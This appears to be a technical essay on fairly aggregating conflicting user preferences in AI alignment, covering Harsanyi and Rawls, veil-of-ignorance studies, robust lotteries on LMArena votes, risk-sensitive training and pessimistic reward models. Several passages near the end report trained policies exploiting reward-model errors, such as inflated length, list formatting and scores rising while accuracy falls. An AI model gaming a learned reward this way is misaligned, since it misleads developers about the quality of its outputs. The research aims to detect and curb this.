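The rules for unknown probabilities are for one person choosing without knowing the state of the world. The disagreement between M and N involves no such uncertainty, but a well-known argument applies the rules to it by having someone choose a policy for everybody as if they were about to become one of the users and didn't know which one.

The argument assumes that a fair choice must not favor the person making it. Someone who knows they belong to M can pick A out of self-interest. Someone who doesn't know their group can protect themselves only by protecting everyone they might turn out to be. They are making an ordinary decision under uncertainty, with the users as the possible states, so any rule for making such decisions can also settle disagreement among users. *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate* (2021) lists the classic rules for choosing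 without given probabilities. Treating all possibilities as equally likely leads to expected satisfaction, Wald's maximin to the worst-off-group criterion, and Savage's rule to minimax regret.

### Harsanyi's equal chances

The economist John Harsanyi chose equal probabilities. A rich man who prefers capitalism because he would lose his money under socialism expresses a personal preference. In Harsanyi's view, he makes a moral judgment only if he chooses as though he had the same chance, 1/n, of taking the place of each of the n members of society, including that person's tastes. If he maximizes expected utility, he picks the option with the highest average utility. In the running example, he has a 60% chance of being in M, so he picks B.

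Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, also reached a sum of utilities by a route that doesn't require anyone to imagine being someone else. His aggregation theorem assumes that each person's preferences follow expected utility theory, that the social ranking of policies does too, and that, in the wording of *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, a prospect that is at least as good for everyone is at least as good overall.

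The proof for two groups is short. If two policies give M the same utility and N the same utility, everyone is indifferent between them, so the social ranking must be indifferent too. The social utility W therefore depends only on the pair of group utilities. Now toss a fair coin between two policies. Each group's expected utility is the average of what it gets from the two, and W must also be the average of its two values. Only a linear function turns averages into averages in this way, so

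W(π) = a · U(π, M) + b · U(π, N) + c,

and a and b can't be negative, because a gain for everyone must not count as a loss.

The theorem rules out the worst-off-group criterion. Suppose response E, worth 0.1 to M and 1.0 to N, is available again. The least satisfied group gets 0.2 from B, 0.1 from E and 0.55 from the best mixture of the two, so the criterion ranks that mixture above both B and E. A ranking that follows expected utility never puts a mixture above both of its parts. Anyone who accepts the criterion must therefore deny that the social ranking should follow expected utility.

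But the theorem doesn't determine a and b. *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism* notes that the theorem allows some people's votes to count for more than others'. Depending on the weights, any of the four responses could rank first. To weight every user equally, Harsanyi needs both the equal chances and a common scale for the users' utilities.

### Rawls's veil of ignorance

John Rawls imagined people choosing the principles of their society behind a "veil of ignorance", which hides from them their own position, talents and interests. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971, revised 1999), he argued that they would require social and economic inequalities to be "to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged members of society" (quoted in *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles*), rather than choose the highest average. Applied to utilities in the running example, this difference principle leads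 to D.

Rawls accepted that equal probabilities would be reasonable if the choosers used probabilities at all, but he objected to using any that lack a basis in evidence. The 60% in the running example doesn't provide that basis, because it is the share of users who belong to M. It would be a person's chance of being in M only if their identity were drawn at random. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, replies that the equal chances can also express a moral principle, that everyone's interests deserve the same weight from the start. This reply is reasonable and doesn't require a random draw, but it assumes equal weighting instead of deriving it from rational choice behind the veil.

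Most of Harsanyi's article argues against maximin. In one example, you live in New York and have two job offers, a dull, badly paid one there and an excellent one in Chicago that you can take only if you fly. The plane might crash, so under maximin you should stay in New York, however small the risk and however good the Chicago job. Harsanyi's moral examples have the same structure. A doctor has enough antibiotic for one of two patients with pneumonia, one otherwise healthy and the other dying of cancer. The difference principle requires giving it to the cancer patient, who gains a few months, and letting the other patient die.

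Harsanyi also argues that nobody can avoid probabilities. If you choose between a bet that pays $100 if a candidate wins and one that pays $100 if the candidate loses, your choice shows whether you think the candidate's chance of winning is above or below one half. In his view, a person who follows maximin merely gives the worst case a probability close to one. This argument is weaker than the examples because, although any single choice fits some probability, no probability fits both choices in Ellsberg's urn. Which case is worst also depends on the policy, since N does worst under B and M does worst under E.

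Rawls made several replies:

- *Maximin as a standard of fairness doesn't depend on maximin as a rule for gambling.* Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, calls them "two very different things" and sets out to defend the first without the second. If he succeeds, the flight to Chicago is beside the point, though the antibiotic isn't.
- *The principle is for large-scale institutions*, not for a doctor choosing between patients. Harsanyi answers that a country dividing its medical budget faces the doctor's problem with several hundred thousand patients, and asks at what number of people morality is supposed to change.
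- *Utilities measured through gambles only show how much people like gambling*, which has no moral importance. Harsanyi answers that someone who pays $5 for a one in a thousand chance of $1,000 reveals how badly they want the $1,000.

The second reply is hard to apply to a language model, because one answer to one user is a small-scale matter but the policy behind it shapes answers to millions. Even at that scale, *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* reports that scholars disagree about whether private companies are among the institutions Rawls's principles govern.

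Harsanyi's examples are strong evidence against giving the worst-off absolute priority, but they don't show that the worst-off deserve no priority. A developer who gives them absolute priority meets the same problem when there is a group that no response satisfies.

### An observer who is averse to ambiguity

Both men assume a particular attitude to uncertainty. Harsanyi's observer treats not knowing who they will be as an equal chance of being each person, and Rawls's observer considers only the worst case. Gajdos and Kandil (2007) leave this attitude open in *The ignorant observer*. Their observer has a set of probability distributions over identities, and complete ignorance means that the set contains every distribution.

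Their axioms resemble those behind maxmin expected utility, including a preference for hedging. They also require that names not matter, and that mixing two policies bring no benefit if both have the same worst case. The observer must then rank policies by

V(π) = θ · (utility of the worst-off person) + (1 − θ) · (average utility),

where θ lies between 0 and 1. Harsanyi's criterion is the case θ = 0 and Rawls's the case θ = 1. Gajdos and Kandil conclude that impartiality can't settle the dispute, since observers with any θ are equally impartial. They find θ = 1 implausible because such an observer would be at least as happy to be the worst-off person for certain as not to know who they will be.

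With the utilities in the running example, the formula works like Ellsberg's rule, with θ as the weight on the worst case. As θ rises, the choice moves from B to C and then to D.

Gajdos and Kandil, however, rescale each person's utilities so that the worst possible outcome counts as 0 and the best as 1, because they assume as an axiom that everyone faces the same range of well-being from behind the veil. On that scale, A, B, C and D are worth 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0 to M, and 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1 to N. The formula now picks B for θ below 0.375 and C above. It never picks D, even at θ = 1, because each group's utility on this scale is 1 minus twice its original regret. Putting the worst-off person first is therefore the same as minimizing the largest regret, and it has the same weakness, since adding E changes the choice at θ = 1 from C to D.

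In *Impartial Evaluation under Ambiguity*, Bradley studies an observer who is uncertain about the state of the world. He finds that very weak conditions of rationality and sympathy for individuals require the observer to be neutral toward uncertainty. Making the observer averse to ambiguity in that setting therefore means giving up one of these conditions.

### What groups chose in the laboratory

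Harsanyi and Rawls each predicted what people would choose behind a veil. Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, tested the predictions with groups of five students at universities in Manitoba, Maryland, Florida and Warsaw. The students first studied four principles for distributing income:

- make the lowest income as high as possible
- make the average as high as possible
- make the average as high as possible above a guaranteed floor
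- make the average as high as possible while limiting the gap between richest and poorest

In the standard version, students practiced with small payments and then discussed the principles for about 25 minutes on average. If they agreed unanimously in a secret ballot, the experimenters used the chosen principle to select an income distribution and gave each student a random place in it.

Of the 81 groups that chose a principle, about three quarters chose the highest average above a floor. Ten chose the highest average with no floor, and one chose the highest minimum. The pattern was similar at all four sites, but the Polish groups set a much higher floor, averaging about $19,700 a year, compared with $10,300 to $11,300 at the North American sites.

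In the recorded discussions, students wanted nobody to go hungry but worried that generous transfers would discourage work. There is no obvious equivalent of that worry when a model answers a question, so the groups might have given the worst-off more if they had been choosing how a model should respond. The stakes were also small, at one dollar for every $10,000 of income. Still, the result is evidence against both philosophers' predictions.

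The same principle is easy to apply to responses. In the running example, a floor of up to 0.2 selects B, a floor above 0.2 and up to 0.35 selects C, and a floor above 0.35 and up to 0.5 selects D. Most of the disagreement between Harsanyi and Rawls thus becomes a disagreement about where to put the floor.

### Principles for an AI assistant

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, ran five online studies with 2,508 participants. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees from fields of unequal density, with an AI assistant to help. The other three members were computer-controlled, though in most of the studies participants believed they were people. The participant chose whether the assistant would follow the principle "Collect as many trees as possible", which meant helping those with the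 best fields, or a principle of helping the most disadvantaged. Some participants knew which field they had, while others chose behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their field.

The veil made people more likely to put the worst-off first. In the second study, with 890 recruits, it multiplied the odds of that choice by 2.6, which would turn an even split into 72% to 28%. The odds ratio was 9.3 in the smaller first study (confidence interval 2.7 to 38) and 2.2 in a version that participants played as a real-time game. The veil had no significant effect in the fifth study, which labeled the principles only "A" and "B" and showed participants charts of the results.

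Weidinger and colleagues then gave participants a new field and asked which principle they would choose for another round. In the second study, among people who had put the worst-off first and now stood to gain from switching, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil kept their principle, compared with 30% of those who had known their position. People who had chosen the largest total and now had a reason to switch kept it at similar rates whether they had chosen behind the veil (29%) or not (33%).

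These results help test whether disagreement works like uncertainty. If people behind the veil were protecting themselves, their attitude to risk should predict their choices. In the first study, it accounted for about 6.5% of the variation, while mentions of fairness in people's explanations accounted for 51%. That fits Rawls's claim that the case for prioritizing the worst-off doesn't rest on a rule for choosing under uncertainty. But people gave their explanations after choosing, so some may have cited fairness to justify a choice they had made for other reasons. The effect also persisted in the fourth study, where participants knew that the other three were bots and so had nobody else to be fair to.

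The two sets of experiments seem to conflict on how much people favor the worst-off, possibly because Weidinger and colleagues offered only two principles. Given that choice, someone who wants a guaranteed minimum may well choose help for the disadvantaged over the largest total. Weidinger and colleagues propose testing principles that combine a guarantee with maximization.

Trees and dollars are also measured in units that are the same for everyone. The experiments test how people would divide something they all want, but M and N want different responses, so someone must first decide how to compare a response's value to one group with its value to the other.

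### Comparing one person's utility with another's

Harsanyi thinks comparing different people's satisfaction makes sense because the same psychological laws apply to everyone. If I had your biology and life history, I would have your preferences. So when I compare your satisfaction with mine, I am comparing two states I could be in, and I may be wrong about one of them for lack of information. He adds that we make these comparisons all the time, for example when we decide which friend needs our help more. His argument explains what a comparison means, but a developer still has no procedure for making one from millions of anonymous votes.

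The running example has so far assumed that N's favorite response is worth only half as much to N as M's favorite is to M. Suppose we decide instead that each group's favorite counts as 1. N's utilities double, and M's stay the same:

| Response | Utility for M | Utility for N | Average | Lower of the two | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
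| C | 0.75 | 0.7 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| D | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Three criteria that had selected different responses now all select C. The preference game with reliable choices still selects A, because nobody's ranking has changed. The next table shows which single response each method selects under this and other changes of scale.

| Change to the utilities | Expected satisfaction | Worst-off group | Minimax regret | Preference game, reliable choices |
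|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | B | D | C | A |
| Double N's | C | C | C | A |
| Add 1 to N's | B | A | C | A |
| Scale each group from 0 to 1 | B | C | C | A |
| Square everyone's | A | D | B | A |

Expected satisfaction and minimax regret need comparable *differences*. The developer must be able to tell whether N gains more from a change than M loses, but doesn't need to know which group is better off. The worst-off-group criterion needs comparable *levels*. The developer must judge who is worse off, but not by how much, so squaring all the utilities doesn't affect the criterion's choice of a single response. With lotteries, it needs comparable differences as well. Harsanyi grants that needing only to judge who is worse off makes maximin useful as an approximation in fields such as income tax design. The preference game needs neither kind of comparison.

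The game's independence from any scale is an advantage, because the developer doesn't have to defend one and nobody can change the result by arguing about one. A developer who uses MaxMin-RLHF has to choose a scale.

The drawback is that the game's choice doesn't reflect comparisons between the two groups' utilities, even when they are well founded. Suppose the developer has good evidence that the doubled figures are correct. Moving from A to C then lowers the utility of each member of M by 0.25, raises that of each member of N by 0.70, and leaves the two groups almost equally satisfied. All the utility-based criteria favor the move, but the game still rejects it. If choices are noisy, the game can recover some of this information. With the doubled utilities and β = 5 for everyone, C beats A with 52%, B with 52% and D with 54%, so all four criteria pick C. This works only if N's choices really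 are more consistent. If the doubling is just a different way of writing down the same preferences, the votes and the game's choice don't change.

Setting everyone's favorite to 1 also involves a comparison, because it assumes that the best available response satisfies each group equally. That would be wrong if the list contained nothing that N likes much. Rawls criticized the related practice of equating everyone's highest and lowest levels as arbitrary, and Harsanyi agreed that it was artificial. A developer without good evidence about scales can at least recompute the choices under several plausible ones. In the second table, C is the most frequent choice under the three utility-based criteria, and the choice of A depends least on any scale.

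### Equal chances and equal outcomes

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi's premise that the social ranking should follow expected utility. Suppose two groups are equally large, response X is worth 1 to the first and 0 to the second, and response Y is the reverse. A model can always answer X, or it can toss a fair coin between X and Y for each request. The average utility is one half either way, so Harsanyi's observer is indifferent. The observer doesn't know which group they will belong to, so they have a one-half chance of getting the response they prefer under either policy. Diamond thought the coin toss was fairer because it gives everyone that chance even after their group is known.

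Whenever θ is above zero, Gajdos and Kandil's formula ranks the coin toss above always answering X, as Diamond does. Always answering X is worth (1 − θ)/2, and the coin toss is worth 1/2. But if there is a third group of the same size that gets nothing from either response, the worst-off person has 0 in every case. The formula then ranks the coin toss no higher than always answering X, even though the toss still shares chances between the other two groups. Gajdos and Kandil acknowledge this flaw and don't claim that theirs is the only reasonable rule.

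They think an alternative by Grant, Kajii, Polak and Safra gives a deeper answer to Diamond. In that model, the observer cares whether the luck lies in which person one becomes or in what happens to that person. The observer transforms each person's expected utility with a function that flattens as utility rises, then averages the results. If the function is the square root, always answering X scores 0.5 and the coin toss scores 0.71. In the running example, with the original utilities, C scores highest under this rule.

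These rules all treat a fair chance of a good response as equal to a certain mediocre response with the same expected utility, which is harder to accept. Before the draw, every user has higher expected utility under the best mixture of B and E than under D. After the draw, 49% of users have a response worth 0.2 or less to them, while nobody does under D. The square-root rule ranks the two options differently depending on whether we judge before or after the draw. If we apply the square root to expected utilities, the mixture scores 0.74 and D scores 0.71. If we apply it to the utilities people receive, the mixture drops to 0.68 and D ranks higher.

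The right timing depends on how often the same user meets the same conflict. A user who meets it in a hundred separate requests, with an independent draw each time, averages about 0.55, give or take about 0.04, so equal chances lead to nearly equal outcomes. But a user who asks a single question about a medical diagnosis gets only one draw. For prompts like that, a developer who cares about the worst-off should judge by the response each user receives, which in this example means answering D every time.

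## Setting the degree of caution and measuring its price

A developer can give the worst-off group some priority without giving it absolute priority. Most methods for protecting that group, or for guarding against errors, have a setting that controls how cautious the policy is. More caution usually lowers average satisfaction, and we can define its price as the average satisfaction lost for each unit of satisfaction that the worst-off group gains.

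### The price in the running example

| Policy | Average utility | Utility of the worst-off group | Price of the step from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.00 | – |
| B | 0.62 | 0.20 | None, since both figures rise |
| One third B, two thirds C | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.2 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.6 |

Moving from A to B improves both the average and the worst-off group's result. Moving from B to C gives the worst-off group another 0.15 and lowers the average by 0.03, a loss of 0.2 in the average per unit the group gains. Moving from C to D gives the group the same 0.15 but lowers the average by 0.09. A developer who can use lotteries can also choose any mixture of B and C, such as the one that minimizes the largest regret.

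The average already includes N's gains, so a positive price means that M loses more in total than N gains. Accepting that price makes sense only for someone who thinks that a gain for the worst-off counts extra. How much extra is a moral judgment, but it can be stated as the highest price one would accept. With Gajdos and Kandil's weight θ on the worst-off person, that price is θ/(1 − θ), so the choice moves from B to C at θ = 1/6 and from C to D at θ = 3/8.

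Each unit gained by the worst-off group lowers expected satisfaction more when that group is smaller. If N made up only 10% of users, expected satisfaction would fall by 0.8 per unit gained in the step from B to C and by 1.4 in the step from C to D.

The sacrifice that caution requires also depends on which responses are available. If response E, N's favorite, is available again, the mixture of B and E that gives both groups 0.55 beats D on both figures, and moving from B to that mixture gives up only 0.2 for each unit gained. Searching for better responses may therefore help the worst-off more than a more cautious setting.

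### How robust lotteries work

Khalaf and colleagues start from the problem that maximal lotteries can change abruptly when the mix of users changes slightly. In their example, English and Spanish speakers compare three models. Among English speakers, 80% prefer model 1 to each of the other two, and 80% prefer model 2 to model 3. Spanish speakers have the same preferences except that 80% prefer model 3 to model 1, so their majority preferences form a cycle.

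Let s be the share of English speakers. In the combined population, model 1's margin over model 3 is 0.6(2s − 1). If s is below one half, this margin is negative, and the maximal lottery gives the three models probabilities in the ratio 1 : (1 − 2s) : 1. As s approaches one half from below, the lottery approaches (1/2, 0, 1/2). Once s passes one half, model 1 beats the other two models and the lottery jumps to (1, 0, 0). Spanish speakers then always get model 1, although 80% of them prefer model 3.

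A robust lottery maximizes the lowest win rate over all rivals and over a range of population mixes. The radius ρ sets the width of the range, which contains every mix that differs from the expected one by moving at most a share ρ of users between groups. At ρ = 0, the result is the ordinary maximal lottery. At ρ = 1, the range includes populations made up of a single group. If we expect 60% English speakers, the example gives:

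| ρ | Share of English speakers | Robust lottery | Its lowest win rate in the range | Lowest win rate of always using model 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | (1, 0, 0) | 50% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 40% to 80% | (10/11, 1/11, 0) | 47.3% | 44% |
| 1 | 0% to 100% | (2/3, 1/3, 0) | 40% | 20% |

At ρ = 1, the guarantee for English speakers falls from 50% to 40%, and the guarantee for Spanish speakers rises from 20% to 40%. Model 2 gets a third of the probability because it beats model 3, the model that makes model 1 risky in Spanish.

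A linear program finds the lottery, and the program's size grows with the number of models times the number of groups. When ρ is small, the worst mix against a given rival moves a share ρ of users from the group where the lottery's margin is highest to the group where it is lowest. The guaranteed margin against that rival is therefore the average margin minus ρ times the gap between those two margins. The program maximizes the lowest guaranteed margin over all rivals. The full version also handles a larger ρ, where the best group may contain less than a share ρ of users. A developer can add other linear constraints, such as a limit on the average cost per request.

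Khalaf and colleagues give a rule for choosing ρ when the only uncertainty is sampling error in the groups' shares:

ρ = √(K/n) + √((2/n) · log(2/δ)), but at most 1.

K is the number of groups, n is the number of votes used to estimate their shares, and δ is the accepted chance that the true mix lies outside the range. With four groups and δ = 0.05, the rule gives a ρ of 0.24 for 400 votes and about 0.024 for 37,109 votes, the number in the LMArena experiment described below. Sampling error therefore justifies very little caution on a large leaderboard. Choosing a larger ρ requires another reason, such as a launch in a new country.

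The theorem behind the rule guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the lottery's lowest margin under the true mix is no worse than −4ρ. But a lemma in the same proof implies a bound of −2ρ for the ordinary maximal lottery, so the theorem doesn't show that this choice of ρ improves on ρ = 0. The theorem also assumes that the developer knows the win rates within each group exactly.

Robust lotteries lose population consistency when there are three or more options. A lottery can be the robust choice for each of two datasets but not for the merged data, because merging can change which mix is worst. The best guarantee for the merged data is still at least the weighted average of the two separate guarantees. Robust lotteries are still unaffected by clones, including inferior ones such as older versions of the same model.

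Robust lotteries also select an option outright if no rival beats it under any mix in the range. In the running example, M remains at least half of the users for any ρ up to 0.1, so the robust lottery stays at A. A larger ρ gives D some probability, and from ρ = 0.6 the lottery picks A or D with equal probability. Compared with A, this even lottery lowers average utility by 0.05 and gives N 0.25. Switching from A to C would lower the average by only 0.01 and give N 0.35. Robust lotteries protect groups from losing comparisons, and using them to make those groups more satisfied can lower average utility more than necessary.

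### Robust lotteries on real votes

The LMArena experiment covers 23 models and four prompt languages, and English accounts for 71% of the votes. The maximal lottery always uses Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust lottery at ρ = 1 uses it 36% of the time, DeepSeek R1 30%, an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick 27%, and Claude Opus 4 7%. The table shows their win rates against the strongest rival in each language.

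| Language | Maximal lottery | Robust lottery | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 48.7% | 45.2% | −3.5 |
| Polish | 47.8% | 43.9% | −3.9 |
| Chinese | 33.3% | 43.9% | +10.6 |
| Russian | 28.6% | 43.9% | +15.4 |

If we weight the languages by their votes, the average of these win rates falls by about 0.8 points, while the lowest rises by 15.4. The average therefore falls by about 0.05 points for each point the lowest gains, which is a very small loss. The robust lottery also costs more to run, about $1.60 per million input tokens compared with $1.25, mostly because Opus 4 is expensive.

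However, there is little data for the smaller languages. The 23 models form 253 pairs, which average only 14 Russian and 10 Chinese votes each. A win rate based on 14 votes has a standard error of about 13 points, and the lowest of 22 such estimates will usually be too low. Gemini is therefore probably not as weak in Russian as its 28.6% suggests, and the benefit of the robust lottery is probably overestimated too.

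The same problem affects the paper's evidence that language groups disagree. For each pair of models, Khalaf and colleagues calculate how often two randomly drawn language groups have opposite majorities. The five highest rates are between 42% and 47%. In the pair with the highest rate, English speakers prefer the thinking version of Opus 4 to Gemini 2.0 Flash, while speakers of the other three languages prefer Gemini. But this comparison has 54 English votes, 17 Polish, 10 Russian and only 5 Chinese, so some of the reversals may be due to chance.

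Tests on held-out votes are more convincing. Khalaf and colleagues computed lotteries from 80% of the votes and evaluated them on the other 20%. As ρ increased, the win rate in the worst-served languages rose and the win rate in the best-served ones fell modestly. The gap between training and held-out win rates shrank from about 6 points at ρ = 0 to about 2 points at ρ = 1. Spreading probability over several models makes the result depend less on luck in any one model's comparisons. They found similar results on HUMAINE, another set of votes, when they grouped people by ethnicity.

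A system that routes requests can detect the language of a prompt, so it doesn't need to use the same lottery for every language. On the Polish votes alone, the maximal lottery always uses OpenAI's o3, and on the English votes it uses Gemini 2.5 Pro 75% of the time. Separate lotteries would avoid the loss that comes with caution, as GLHF does by using each user's groups, but they would be unreliable for languages with few votes. Robust lotteries make more sense for differences that the system can't detect.

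### Averaging over the worst outcomes

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average over the worst fraction q of outcomes, so it is less extreme than a minimum. In the running example, it is the average satisfaction of the least satisfied fraction q of users. This equals expected satisfaction at q = 1 and the utility of group N at q = 0.4 or less. B has the highest CVaR if q is above 0.8, C if q is between 0.64 and 0.8, and D if q is below 0.64. Maximizing CVaR is a form of maxmin expected utility, because CVaR equals the lowest average over all populations in which no user counts more than 1/q times as much as before.

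*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* uses such measures to define a risk-sensitive preference game. A response's value in this game is either its average win rate against only the opponent's most damaging responses or its entropic risk, a smoother measure that gives exponentially more weight to low win rates. One model can still play both sides. Training provably converges to a single equilibrium if the KL penalty is strong enough relative to the risk aversion. Small batches give biased estimates of these measures, so the algorithm tracks the bias and subtracts it.

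This kind of caution about opponents may do nothing for a minority of users. In the running example with reliable choices, A does at least as well as any other response against every possible opponent. Every tail measure over opponents therefore still selects A, and N still gets nothing. The framework also allows tail measures over prompts or groups of annotators, but the main experiments use opponents.

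The experiments trained models on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset that rates responses for both helpfulness and harm. A policy won a comparison only if a language model preferred its response and a separate harm model scored it as safer. The table shows win rates, in percent, on the worst 12.5% of prompts in four test sets. All five models use the same training algorithm.

| Measure used in training | Random prompts | Safety conflicts with preference | Severe harm | Mild harm |
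|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 27.1 | 33.8 | 57.2 | 50.8 |
| Entropic risk, τ = 10 | 37.1 | 40.3 | 60.9 | 53.6 |
| Entropic risk, τ = 5 | 30.8 | 37.1 | 54.8 | 48.8 |
| CVaR, q = 0.25 | 36.8 | 37.2 | 56.5 | 49.4 |
| CVaR, q = 0.125 | 30.8 | 34.2 | 56.8 | 48.6 |

All four risk-sensitive models did better than the neutral one on the first two test sets, but only the model with τ = 10 did better on all four sets. Reducing q from 0.25 to 0.125, which makes CVaR more extreme, lowered the result on three of the sets. Each set had 100 prompts, so these figures depend on about a dozen prompts each, and the reported spreads are between 5 and 12 points.

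### Whether caution can be free

The paper also found no significant drop in how often the judge preferred the risk-sensitive models' responses, and it describes the result as robustness "without a performance tax". The robust-lottery paper measures something different, so this finding does not necessarily contradict its results, in which English and Polish speakers did worse so that others could do better.

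The maximal lottery already has the best possible guarantee on the pooled votes, 50%, so a more cautious lottery can't improve on it and will usually do worse. A trained language model is rarely optimal by any measure, so better training can improve both the average and the tail, like a move from A to B in the running example. Improving the tail requires a lower average only after those improvements are used up.

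The experiments could also have missed a modest loss in performance. With 100 prompts, a win rate can have a standard error of up to 5 points, which is more than English speakers lost on LMArena. The tail tests used eight fixed opponents, including the untrained model at such high randomness that its text is close to gibberish. A policy could keep beating these opponents while doing worse against a strong one. The results are reasonable evidence that risk-sensitive training can improve a model, but not that caution generally comes without a loss in performance.

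Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measure this more directly in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*. They train each model to maximize the average reward over the worst fraction q of its responses to each prompt. The table compares a very cautious version of Pythia-70M, a very small model, with a nearly neutral version. Higher scores are better.

| Task | Responses counted in the evaluation | Trained with q = 0.1 | Trained with q = 0.9 |
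|---|---|---|---|
| Positive movie reviews | Worst 80% | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Positive movie reviews | Worst 20% | 0.66 | 0.29 |
| Harmless answers | Worst 80% | 9.14 | 8.74 |
| Harmless answers | Worst 20% | 8.48 | 5.57 |

On movie reviews, caution lowers the score by 0.10 near the average and raises it by 0.37 in the tail, a loss of about 0.27 points near the average for each point gained in the tail. This ratio is rough because the standard deviation between training runs was about 0.25. On harmless answers, the cautious model is better by both measures. This may be because very harmful answers lower the average so much that preventing them also improves it.

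Liu, Wu and colleagues also trained a single model that takes q as an input, much as MAESTRO's model takes a trade-off between objectives. The q input added about 1% to the number of parameters, and the model came close to models trained separately for each q, even at values it had not seen in training. Stating q in the prompt worked less well than building it into the parameters. With such a model, a developer can measure what is lost through caution at many values of q after one training run.

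### Caution about reward models

Developers can also be more or less cautious about a reward model's errors. Hahami and colleagues derive how much to lower a response's score when several reward models disagree about it. They imagine an adversary who may replace the estimated distribution of a response's reward with a worse one, but who pays λ times the KL divergence between the two, where λ is also the weight of the KL penalty in RLHF. The worst case is

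−λ · log(average of exp(−r/λ)),

with the average taken over the estimates r of the response's reward. If the estimates follow a normal distribution, this equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2λ. As λ grows, the score approaches the plain mean. As λ approaches zero, it approaches the lowest estimate in the ensemble.

Suppose that eight of ten reward models score a response at 1 and two score it at 0:

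| λ | Exact worst case | Mean minus variance/(2λ) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.08 | −0.80 |

The simpler formula works well when λ is large. At λ = 0.05 it gives a score of −0.80, although no reward model scored the response below 0. Hahami and colleagues call this over-pessimistic, but they still recommend the formula as a default because small ensembles give poor estimates of anything beyond the mean and variance. Even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71% with five models.

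The formula also ties two settings together, so a developer who lowers λ to let the policy move further from the reference also makes the scores more pessimistic. This may be reasonable, since a policy with more freedom can exploit more errors, but Hahami and colleagues note that the two weights don't have to be equal. The formula also depends on calibration, meaning that the reward models disagree more where they are more likely to be wrong. If all ten models make the same mistake, the variance is zero and the formula offers no protection. The minimum has the same problem, and it can do worse than the mean when an ensemble is small or its members are too similar.

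*Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* (Gupta, Fisch and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to preference models. While the policy trains, an adversary adjusts the preference model against the policy's current responses, but is penalized for changing the model's predictions on the kinds of responses that people compared. The policy can rely on preferences that the data support, but gains little from unusual responses whose high win rates are guesses. Gupta and colleagues call this method P3O, and a version with a reward model PRPO.

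They tested both methods, P3O and PRPO, on summaries and on helpful dialogue, with Gemini 1.5 Flash as the judge. On summaries, P3O and PRPO had higher win rates than DPO, ordinary reinforcement learning and a version of NLHF, all of which produced overly long summaries. On dialogue, ordinary reinforcement learning and NLHF gave responses 40 to 50% longer than those of P3O and PRPO. Ordinary reinforcement learning formatted nearly every response as a list, and NLHF did so for more than half.

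In direct comparisons on dialogue, the judge nevertheless preferred NLHF's responses to those of the pessimistic methods. P3O and PRPO did much better when Gupta and colleagues asked for responses that were both helpful and concise. Whether pessimism made responses worse on this task therefore depends on whether users want the longer ones. The judge's preferences can't show this, because the judge favors longer responses, as the preference model does.

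Their results also show that a stronger KL penalty doesn't reliably add caution. On summaries, ordinary reinforcement learning exploited length while staying closer to the reference policy than P3O and PRPO did. The penalty limits every change in the policy, whether or not the change exploits an error. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) similarly found that, with a pessimistic reward model, training without any KL penalty produced a high-quality policy far from the reference, which a strong penalty would have ruled out. Pessimism can also help without further training. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves, in a deliberately simplified model, that pessimism improves the choice of the best among several sampled responses.

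### Choosing and checking the setting

A developer can choose the degree of caution by measuring the price at several settings:

1. Fix the groups and the utility scale before looking at any results.
2. Train or compute policies at several settings, from no caution to the maximum. The setting might be θ, ρ, q or the penalty for variance.
3. Measure the average satisfaction and the satisfaction of each group on users whose data played no part in training. Plot the average against the lowest group's figure, and discard any policy that another one beats on both, as B beats A.
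4. Calculate the price of each step, and stop before the first step that costs more than the worst-off group's gain seems worth. In the running example, someone willing to pay up to 0.5 stops at C. If the developer can mix policies, the price never falls as caution increases, so no cheaper step comes later.
5. Repeat the measurement with new users and with groups left out of the choice. For instance, a developer could choose ρ using three languages and test it on a fourth. If the gain disappears or a different group comes last, the setting may have been fitted to noise.

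Estimating a win rate with a standard error of 2 percentage points takes about 625 votes, so small groups may need extra data. Ratings from a modest sample of each group would also help, because a coin toss between A and D can rank above C when options are compared by win rate.

Several signs suggest too little caution:

- *The learned score and an independent measure move apart.* *Two-Step Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Actions* (2024) uses this as a test of whether a method is pessimistic enough. *G3PO* (2026) gives an example in which training on math problems for three times the usual period raised a learned score from 0.65 to 0.91 and made responses 2.4 times as long, while accuracy fell by 1.6 points. Accuracy fell by only 0.5 points with a method that used the learned score only to rank answers a checker had graded the same.
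- *Responses drift toward one style*, such as long answers or lists, without users asking for it.
- *Win rates fall sharply on held-out votes.*
- *A small change in the groups' shares switches the policy*, as when the share of English speakers passes one half.

Other signs suggest too much:

- *The average keeps falling, but the worst-off group no longer gains*, as happens with a group that no available response satisfies.
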